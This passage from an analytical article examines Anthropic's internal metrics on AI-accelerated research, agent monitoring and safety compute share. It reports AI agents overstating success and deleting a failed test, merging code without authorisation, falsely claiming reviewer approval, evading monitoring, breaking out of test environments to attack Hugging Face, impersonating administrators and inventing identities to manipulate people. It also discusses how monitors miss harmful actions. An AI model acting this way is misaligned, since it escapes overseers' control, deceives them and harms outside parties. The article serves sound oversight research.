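METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of all Anthropic's progress, so if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for about 0.8 of the extra 1. METR said this estimate was substantially uncertain and thought that causes other than AI had probably influenced the first acceleration in late 2025.

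METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers, by dprkay's count, and some of them credited other factors more than AI. One ranked hiring first, another placed it in the top two, and a third favoured an explanation that METR's text identifies only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

The most serious objection to the 80% figure is that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain the change. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, which work through a problem at length before answering and rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed no such speedup until late 2025, so its acceleration might come from the same improvement in training, made later.

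Epoch AI's data fit the first part of this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index across all developers grew 90% faster after April 2024. *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models best fitted three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

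This history could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Most of METR's earlier period comes after OpenAI's acceleration, so including OpenAI's models would make the earlier trend steeper and any later increase smaller by comparison.

METR can answer part of this objection, since it already accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason the pace is still high a year later. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond its first reasoning models, so a year of fast progress is not enough to show that AI agents are responsible. To settle this, outsiders would need to see how much Anthropic's training methods improved in 2026 and who or what found the improvements. Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, which are probably the closest thing to that evidence.

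Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects on different grounds. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because their extra ideas are worth little until they are tested. Using Redwood Research's formula for combining labour and experiment compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. For example, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain because its exponent is 0.55, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

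The extra compute in that argument is an inference from Anthropic's incentives. How the credit is divided also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because Claude had made them worth buying, Claude also caused some of the gain from those chips. But Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to limit compute, because the chips are what a rule could restrict.

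### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help competing developers move faster.

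METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

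The redactions affect some conclusions much more than others. METR's chart of AECI scores is public, with unreleased models given labels such as "Model 4", so dprkay was able to refit the trend lines and argue about the slope. Outsiders can't re-examine the 80% figure in the same way, because the team's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, as noted by Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the project or see the unredacted report.

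Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the public evidence. That may be so. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they read their expectations into the data. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Full publication might therefore have helped critics as much as supporters.

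### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, and METR has twice reviewed the part about automated R&D. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of other information, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

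Much of the February argument rested on a survey of how staff used Claude. METR had doubts about the survey's sample and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no", an error that can matter in a small survey. METR recommended a larger survey with finer response options, and indicators that would give earlier warning.

The August report covered February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but was noticeably less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

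METR also read a private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less definite than in the public version that the speed-up was below two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought it more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is hard to dispute, because 1.97 is only 0.03 below two and the uncertainty is many times larger.

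These figures bear on whether the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, as METR thought plausible.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of more capable models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting this threshold under the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to its R&D. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating AI R&D, rather than from compute or other inputs.

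In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A few days later, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

On the first condition, METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of a doubling, and its confidence interval extends well above and below that. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 20% above that average for part of the period, the estimate would fall to about 1.6. The policy also covers overall capabilities, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks.

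Other parts of the wording favour Cotra. Anthropic needs only to expect a doubling, and a company that says it may imminently reach one is close to expecting it. The second condition requires only a plausible link to AI, which METR's attribution of 80% seems to satisfy, and even Tadepalli's lower share might. The difference between Anthropic's "imminently" and Cotra's "already" is smaller than the width of METR's confidence interval, so the public evidence can't show which is right.

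### The assessment and the 26% figure

METR's main estimate does not use the R&D Automation Index, and neither Bot Mutiny nor Lorica reports that METR checked the index's figure of 26% for the share of work Claude led in August. The slope of the benchmark scores would have been the same if that share had been 15% or 40%. METR's result therefore does not confirm that Anthropic's judge model rated the work correctly.

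The two sets of findings are compatible in some respects. Anthropic rated none of its work as fully autonomous, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that this might change soon. Claude's share of the work also rose in a year when the models were improving faster.

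METR's faster period begins in October 2025, but Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's work in February 2026, so it can't have caused the first four months of acceleration by leading research. Claude may have helped in ways that count as collaboration, or better training methods may have caused most of the acceleration, as nostalgebraist suspects. Work that Claude led in August would also take time to reach a finished model, so some of its effect probably falls after METR's data end.

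Cotra argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Improving methods takes both labour and experiment compute, and if the two matter equally, researchers' effective speed has to rise by the square of the gain in methods. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for that gain, to allow for uncertainty about its size and AI's part in it, which gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

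Such large gains are hard to get from the August index if its percentages are shares of the time that work took before AI. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and the tenth of the work below AL3 took as long as before, the remaining 64% would have to go more than four times as fast for staff to work four times as fast overall. For a tenfold gain, that 64% would also have to take no time.

If the percentages are shares of current work, the same gains are much easier to reach. If Claude-led work went 20 times as fast as before and collaborative work seven times as fast, the overall gain would be a factor of about 9.8. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing the weights in its index and how long each kind of work took before and after Claude began to lead it.

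## Measuring the oversight of AI agents

At AL4 a person still supervises Claude, but automated monitors have to do most of the watching. The oversight measurement is meant to show how well this works. Anthropic says the measurement covers its "ability to oversee and intervene in actions that AI agents take" on its systems.

According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, the measurement of oversight has several parts: coverage (the share of agent actions that pass through a monitor), review latency (how long a review takes) and the escalation rate (how often a case goes on to closer review). It needs several parts because a lab could keep perfect records of its agents' actions and still be unable to stop a harmful one in time, or have an excellent emergency stop and not know when to use it.

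### Why people can't check every action

In May 2025, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. A year later such access was routine, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). Better training and safeguards had made failures less likely, but each one could do more damage. And if agents fail half as often per task but do ten times as many tasks, there are five times as many failures.

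Claude Code used to ask its users to approve each step, which is an obvious safeguard. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request the more of them they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine.

People cannot approve every step at Anthropic's scale, because a billion decisions in a month is about 370 every second. Wheatley adds that agents pass dozens of separate tasks to sub-agents, so the person who made the original request may never see most of the resulting work.

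In AI research, an unnoticed mistake can also do damage long after the agent has finished. For instance, if an agent introduces an error into the scoring of a safety test, staff might trust a model they should have held back and use it to help build the next one.

### From a proposed action to a human reviewer

An online monitor examines an agent's commands before they take effect. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitor can block or adjust a dangerous action. For example, it could stop an agent that is freeing up disk space from deleting a folder that another team's experiment still needs.

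An online monitor has to be quick because the agent waits for its decision. At 370 decisions a second, each extra second of checking would keep the equivalent of about 370 agents idle at any moment. The monitor also has to judge an action before anyone knows the result. Deleting a folder may be what the user wanted, and the monitor may have little evidence besides the command and the steps that led to it.

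If the monitor allows the action, the computer carries it out. An offline monitor later reads the transcript, the record of what the agent did, and flags it if something looks wrong. It can take more time and see how the job ended, which helps with problems that are hard to recognise from a single step. Selena Zhang of Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for analysing AI agents, gives an example in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026). An agent updating a set of software tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Programmers often have good reasons to delete a test, so the deletion might have passed as routine if the agent's final report hadn't made it misleading.

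But an offline monitor reviews actions after they happen, so it can't prevent them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. Still, blocking the submission would have kept the form from reaching another organisation.

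Anthropic's offline system ranks what it flags, and people read the cases at the top of the list.

### The August figures

The online monitor issued one block per 47,000 decisions (about 0.002%) in August 2026. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is roughly 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day.

If all the decisions came from the roughly 30,000 agents running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. An agent that ran without a break would be blocked about once every six weeks. An engineer who used agents for a few hours a day might rarely see a block, even though one would occur every two minutes across the company.

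The offline monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority, roughly one in 2,000, went to people.

IT之家 also reports that the offline monitor flagged one or two in every thousand pieces of agent activity. If a piece of activity is a transcript, the monitor checked 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, and a person read one in every one to two million. But August's billion decisions come to about 230 million a week, or only two to five per transcript, which would be very few for agents that can work for hours. Anthropic may count activity in units smaller than transcripts, or the offline monitor may cover agents that the online one does not. Another lab that wanted to copy the measurement would need to know which.

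Reading time limits how many transcripts people can review. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, the 50 that people see would take one person about a working day, and reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 full-time staff. But at the same rate, four full-time reviewers could read about 1,000 transcripts a week, 20 times as many as Anthropic reported.

The figure of 50 may also depend more on the reviewers' capacity than on the agents' behavior. If Anthropic sends people the top 50 cases every week, the number will stay at 50 even if the agents start behaving much worse. It would be informative only if every case above a fixed level of seriousness went to a person. A rise from 50 to 200 would then be a warning.

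### The same block rate from very different agents

A rate of one block in 47,000 decisions could mean that the agents hardly ever attempt anything harmful, or that the monitor fails to recognise most harmful actions. The table gives three invented cases, each with a billion decisions and 21,000 blocks.

| Case | Harmful actions attempted | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
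|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rarely misbehave, and the monitor catches 95% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 19,100 |
| Agents misbehave ten times as often, and the monitor catches 95% | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Agents misbehave 50 times as often, and the monitor catches 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1,000 |

The published block rate would be the same in all three cases, although the number of harmful actions that got through ranges from 100 to 80,000.

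Checking the blocks by hand would not be enough to tell these cases apart. The monitor in the bottom row is by far the worst, but 95% of its blocks are justified, so a reviewer who looked only at blocks would probably be impressed. Its mistakes are among the actions it allowed, which that reviewer would not see. In the top row, only 9% of the blocks are justified, so the same reviewer might think that monitor blocks too readily.

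The published rate puts an upper limit on false alarms. Even if every block in August was a mistake, the monitor stopped only about one harmless decision in 47,000. Staff are less likely to push to remove a safeguard that interrupts them so rarely.

Changes in the rate will also be hard to interpret. If agents took smaller steps, and so made twice as many decisions to do the same work, the rate would fall to one in 94,000 even if the number of blocks stayed the same. Publishing the number of blocks per completed task alongside the rate per decision would help with this problem. The rate would also fall if Anthropic raised the level of danger at which the monitor blocks an action. In that case, it would help to rerun the old monitor on a sample of new actions.

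Data from outside Anthropic give a rough idea of how often coding agents misbehave. Zhang studied 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and Transluce's own use of agents. Severe cases of overselling success appeared in around 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of evading monitoring. In some sessions, the agent merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

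That 2% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.002%, because Zhang counted sessions and Anthropic counted decisions. If a typical session had 500 decisions and each bad session contained one severe action, 2% of sessions would be one decision in 25,000, or 0.004%. The session length is a guess, and Anthropic's agents may behave better than the ones in Zhang's data. The online monitor may also not be meant to stop an agent from exaggerating its success. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's monitor misses anything, only that a very low rate per decision is compatible with misbehaviour in a noticeable share of jobs.

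### Numbers that would settle the question

The most useful addition would be a miss rate. To measure it, testers can plant known examples of misbehaviour among ordinary agent activity, in a safe setting, and count how many the monitor misses. According to the Korean summary, for outsiders to verify the oversight figures would require published detection rates on known misbehaviour and red-teaming, in which independent testers try to make the system fail.

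With a miss rate and a check of the blocks, anyone could estimate how many harmful actions agents had attempted:

$$\text{harmful attempts} = \frac{\text{blocks} \times \text{share of blocks that were justified}}{\text{share of planted cases caught}}$$

Suppose reviewers judged that 2,100 of the 21,000 blocks, or 10%, were justified. If the monitor caught 70% of planted cases, that would imply agents attempted about 3,000 harmful actions and 900 got through. If it caught only 20%, they would have attempted 10,500, and 8,400 would have got through. Reviewers could estimate the justified share to within about three percentage points from a random sample of 400 blocks.

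The result depends on how closely the planted cases resemble real misbehaviour. Testers can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of, and an artificial case may be easier to spot than a real one. A single average could also hide a serious weakness. If nine tenths of the planted cases were careless deletions and the rest were attempts to reach private data, a monitor that caught 99% of the first and 40% of the second would score about 93%. Anthropic would do better to publish a separate rate for each kind of harm, even if the categories were broad.

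Reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor didn't flag can't replace planted cases when misbehaviour is rare. If people read 3,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, that could mean 50,000 to 100,000 bad ones each week. Random reading is still worthwhile because it might reveal a kind of problem nobody thought to plant.

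Anthropic would also need to test its two monitors together. If each missed 20% of harmful actions and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would escape both. If they missed the same actions, 20% would escape, and the offline monitor would add nothing. Their mistakes could be related, because labs often build monitors from their own models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research. Like the judge model in the automation index, a monitor that shares its training with the agents may overlook the same things they do.

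Apollo's proposal lists claims about monitoring that evaluators working inside a lab should test, including that monitors cover every setting in which the lab uses agents, that they would detect agents running outside the lab's control, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted. The proposal focuses on whether people would notice a problem and deliberately leaves out blocking. Anthropic's August figures are most relevant to coverage, which was 100% according to the Korean summary.

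Anthropic should state clearly what that 100% is a share of. The count of 30,000 agents is for its most-used platform alone, so agents also run elsewhere in the company. Covering every action on one platform is a weaker achievement than covering every action by every agent. If, for example, a further 5% of the company's agent decisions took place outside the monitored systems, more than 50 million decisions a month would go unmonitored. Listing the number of agents and the coverage for each platform would remove the doubt.

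Response times matter because agents work much faster than reviewers. At one decision every 80 seconds, an agent makes about 1,100 decisions a day, so if a blocked action was part of a larger problem, a review one day later could come after a thousand related steps. That delay may be adequate for studying false alarms, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage. Anthropic could report separately how long it takes to flag a transcript, get it to a reviewer, and shut down an agent once the reviewer decides to. Outsiders would learn more from the slowest cases than from the average, since one serious case that waited six days could matter more than a thousand trivial ones handled within an hour.

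### One month of figures

The oversight figures cover only August. If a serious failure happened on average once every two years, there would be about a 96% chance of seeing none in any given month, even if the monitor did nothing to stop it. A month without serious failures is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works against them.

Anthropic was also changing its safeguards in August, the month the figures cover. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes changes made over the preceding month, after incidents that summer in which Claude models under test gained access to real computer systems. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*, reports that the changes included real-time monitoring. If any of them applied to the agents in the August count, the one-in-47,000 rate is an average over two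 different sets of safeguards. The September rate could then differ even if agents behaved the same way.

Newer models may also be harder to monitor. The monitor is now commonly a language model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and it works less well if the reasoning becomes less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. In December 2026, its researchers reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) that many of these properties were weakening in the frontier models they tested before release, some faster than they had expected.

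A miss rate would therefore go out of date quickly. A monitor that caught 90% of planted cases from one Claude model might catch 70% from the next, and the block rate could fall as a result. Anthropic would have to repeat the test for each new model, ideally before thousands of copies started work.

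## Measuring how computing power is divided

Anthropic's third measurement is the share of AI R&D compute that went to safety research. This was about 6% in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

### Why compute is worth tracking

A lab can test only as many ideas as its chips allow, however many its researchers and agents propose. Compute is also easier to measure than most other inputs to research. A lab can log every job its chips run, but nobody can say exactly how much of a researcher's thinking is about safety.

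In a passage that Wheatley quotes, Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", and so a possible means of slowing development if labs agree to do so. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives two of the company's examples: a lab could reserve some of its compute for safety work, or limit the share that AI research agents may use.

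Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more detailed version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Labs would publish an audited breakdown of their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and then move compute from improving AI capabilities to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. On the AI Futures Project blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. That estimate depends on very uncertain forecasts, but it explains why they care so much about how a lab classifies its computing jobs.

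### What the 6% is a share of

The 6% for safety research is a share of AI R&D compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. If Anthropic used half its compute to serve customers, safety research would get at most 3% of the total. Large training runs probably count as AI R&D, because Anthropic compares the needs of safety research with those of frontier training when it explains the figure.

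Dean and Larsen's proposal includes an example of a disclosure, with invented percentages, that shows how much the choice of total matters.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

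If all the "other R&D" is safety research, safety gets 4% of this lab's compute. That is 5.9% of its R&D compute (4 out of 68), very close to Anthropic's figure. Adding the misuse classifiers to both the safety work and the R&D total gives 11% (8 out of 72). A lab could truthfully publish any of these three numbers as its safety share.

### Two accounts of the 12% figure

Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, which press reports interpret differently. IT之家 reports it as the safety share within AI-driven R&D, the part of the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes reports it as the share of all AI R&D compute used by AI-driven R&D, which would not measure safety work. IT之家's version is more likely because it presents the 12% as the safety share recalculated to count only AI-driven work.

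On that reading, the two figures together imply that AI-driven research used no more than about half of the R&D compute. Otherwise, its safety jobs alone would have used more than 6% of all R&D compute. If AI-driven research used a fifth, safety work made up 4.5% of the remaining R&D compute.

The safety share may be higher in AI-driven R&D because large training runs fall outside it. Those runs use a great deal of compute and count mostly as capability work, so leaving them out would raise the safety share of the rest. The higher share doesn't necessarily mean that Claude cares more about safety than Anthropic's staff do, or that staff prefer to give it safety work.

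### Work that serves both safety and capability

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both less likely to do something harmful and more useful to customers. Anthropic counts mixed work like this as capability work, which is one reason it calls the 6% conservative.

The table shows how much this rule could matter. In each row, jobs that serve only safety use 6% of the R&D compute, and the amount of mixed work is invented.

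| Mixed work, as a share of R&D compute | Safety share if mixed work counts as capability | If it is split evenly | If it counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 30% | 6% | 21% | 36% |

IT之家 and EconoTimes don't report how much of Anthropic's work was mixed, so the true share could be slightly above the "conservative" 6% or several times higher. Anthropic could settle this by reporting mixed work as a third category.

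The rule is strict so that it still works if companies reframe their projects to get around a limit on capability work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) write that they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. The safest definition would count everything a lab does, but then a limit would also restrict safety research and outside access to models, so they exclude some narrow kinds of work. They also think it matters little how a lab classifies jobs that use hardly any compute.

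Dean and Larsen use a rule similar to Anthropic's, counting compute as capabilities if the work improves capabilities at all. A rule like this gives a lab that wants to report a higher safety share a reason to prefer research with no commercial use, even when a mixed project would do more to make its models safe.

### How to sort the jobs

Somebody still has to decide which jobs are mixed, because the chips used give little indication of a job's purpose. One researcher might train a small model to lie in order to test a lie detector, while another trains a similar model to write better code. Both runs could use the same chips for the same number of hours. IT之家 reports Anthropic's rule for mixed work but not how the company applied it to individual jobs, or whether people or Claude sorted them.

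Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a lab would log each research job's owner, chip type, time, code and data. AI and people would then classify the jobs together. The lab would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with odds proportional to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category actually went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such project, though readers would still have to recognise it from the lab's own description.

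Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that auditors need to check that the compute they can see matches the division the lab reports, and that the lab has no other compute they can't see. The second check matters because a lab could accurately report 6% for its own data centres while running capability experiments on chips rented elsewhere.

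Even a good audit may be too imprecise to measure the share of compute spent on safety. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% when companies are actively trying to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error would hardly matter for a lab that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities, but it would be larger than the entire 4% that goes to other R&D in their example.

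### Classifiers and security

Anthropic says the figure is also conservative because it excludes the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that check for dangerous uses of Claude, such as help with making a weapon. These classifiers run alongside the service that customers use, so it makes sense to leave them out of a research total, but the 6% therefore omits much of the compute Anthropic uses to prevent misuse day to day. Designing a better classifier is research and could be part of the 6%, although neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes says so.

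Neither of them mentions work on protecting Claude from theft, either. The omission probably makes little difference to the share, because this work relies more on access controls and security staff than on AI chips. Monitoring Anthropic's own agents could matter more. The monitors checked over a billion decisions in August, and if many of those checks used a language model, they may have used considerable compute. Dean and Larsen put monitoring in a separate category of the log. Interpreting Anthropic's figure would require knowing whether monitoring was counted as safety research, as capability work that supports the agents, or as neither.

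### What a share of compute can't show

One objection is that compute measures spending on chips rather than effort. Anthropic says that safety research often needs less compute. If a lab had 50 people working on safety and 50 on capabilities, and each person on capabilities used 15 times as much compute, safety would get 6.25% of the total. If everyone used the same amount, a 6% share would mean that only six people in 100 worked on safety. Publishing the number of staff in each group would show which case was closer to the truth.

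This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because some safety research needs a lot of compute. The method that Claude agents found in April for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to production-size models, and finding out why could require experiments on large models. A low share might mean that safety researchers need few chips, or that they asked for more and didn't get them. Anthropic could report how much compute its safety teams requested as well as how much they used.

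The share can also fall because safety work has become more efficient. If researchers found a way to run all their safety tests on half as many chips, and the lab left the other half idle, the share would drop from 6% to about 3% with no loss of protection. More efficient classifiers wouldn't change Anthropic's 6%, which excludes them, but they would lower a broader measure that includes them. In Dean and Larsen's example, halving the classifiers' compute would cut the broader safety share from 11% to under 9%. A target for the share would then penalise a lab for making its safety work more efficient.

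One week of data also can't show a trend. For example, if a lab's safety work used 6 of its 100 units of R&D compute in July and a new training run added 50 units in August, safety's share would fall to 4% even though it still used 6 units. Averaging over several months would reduce some of these swings. But safety's share can fall even while the amount of compute it uses grows rapidly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold each year. If R&D compute grew at the same rate, safety researchers would have four times as much compute after a year if their share stayed at 6%, and twice as much if it fell to 3%.

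The amount of compute safety researchers have is a better guide to what they can do, while their share shows whether their resources are keeping up with the work that makes models more powerful. Anthropic would need to publish both, but chip buyers are usually reluctant to reveal exactly how much compute they have. An index that set July's amount at 100 would show growth without revealing the total.

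### OpenAI's 20% pledge

No other frontier lab appears to have published a comparable figure by early December 2026. The closest comparison is OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Fortune (2024) reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never gave the team the promised compute, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips even though its total never came close to 20%. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

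Many people understood OpenAI's 20% pledge as a promise to the team, but OpenAI later described it as a commitment to AI safety in general. If it was a general commitment, the team's share alone can't show whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because other groups may also have received safety compute.

The pledge was also vague about time. According to Quartz, one person said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The pledge applied to compute secured by mid-2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. If the total had tripled, 20% of the original compute would be less than 7% of the new total, and 5% would be 1.7%. The second figure is within the range that the New Yorker reported, so on the narrowest reading OpenAI might have come close to keeping its pledge.

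The age of the hardware matters too. If a team gets 2% of a company's chips and each is a third as fast as the others, the team has only about 0.7% of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would therefore convert all chip-hours into a common unit.

Anthropic's 6% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 1% to 2%. Anthropic's figure is its own estimate for all its safety research, while the OpenAI figure covers one team and comes from journalists' sources. Anthropic also excludes computing power used to serve customers from its total. If the OpenAI figure is a share of all the company's computing power, and half of that served customers, the team had 2% to 4% of the rest.

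## The case for showing the public what happens inside AI companies

Anthropic released its figures during a public debate about slowing AI development, and gave that debate as its reason. As the world considered a slowdown, Anthropic wrote, "the public needs more information". Its argument has three premises:

1. AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, and this could speed up progress until people can no longer control it.
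2. People outside the companies can't see how far this has gone.
3. Governments and the public need shared facts to decide whether to slow development, and to check that companies have kept to any agreement.

Anthropic concludes that labs should publish measurements of what happens inside them.

The second premise has the best support, because no outsider could have worked out from benchmark scores that Claude's share of the work had risen from under 1% to 26%. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before supports part of the first premise, but the claim that people might lose control as a result is a forecast.

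The third premise does not specify who should collect the facts or who should see them. Anthropic wants its figures to serve the public, independent organisations and governments, which need different information. A regulator enforcing a limit needs exact, verified data, which it could get confidentially. Voters need only a rough idea of how fast AI is developing, but that information has to be public.

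### The agent incidents of 2026

The debate became more urgent after AI agents broke out of the closed environments where companies were running them. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) counted three major incidents by early September.

In the best known incident, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In another incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to work on tasks together. Some edited under an administrator's name with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic one. In the third incident, during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities and used them to try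 to manipulate people.

The wiki incident is the strongest of the three arguments for disclosure, because OpenAI apparently knew about it for months before the public did. But Anthropic's three measurements would not have exposed it. Edits that a monitor failed to recognise as a problem would not have raised the block rate, and even 1,000 blocked edits would have raised it by only one block per million decisions in a month with a billion decisions. The public needs reports of individual incidents as well as rates to learn about cases like this.

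On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, made a similar case at a US Senate hearing on agent attacks. In his written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), he argued that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems doing. A record of such events is easier to agree on than an estimate of future risk.

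### Amodei's essay on slowing down

Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown came out on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic released its measurements five days later. The company had already called in June for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, The Next Web reported.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what large groups of agents might do. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

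Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. "Pacing" means that they take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. The plan has three steps, and each depends on measurement in a different way:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.
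- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need a common way to measure that rate.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, whose compliance would be much harder to check.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Its three measurements are less useful for the second, because none of them measures how capable the models are. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a specified level of capability get built. A jump in the 26% figure might be an early sign of faster progress, but it couldn't show whether a lab had broken a capability limit.

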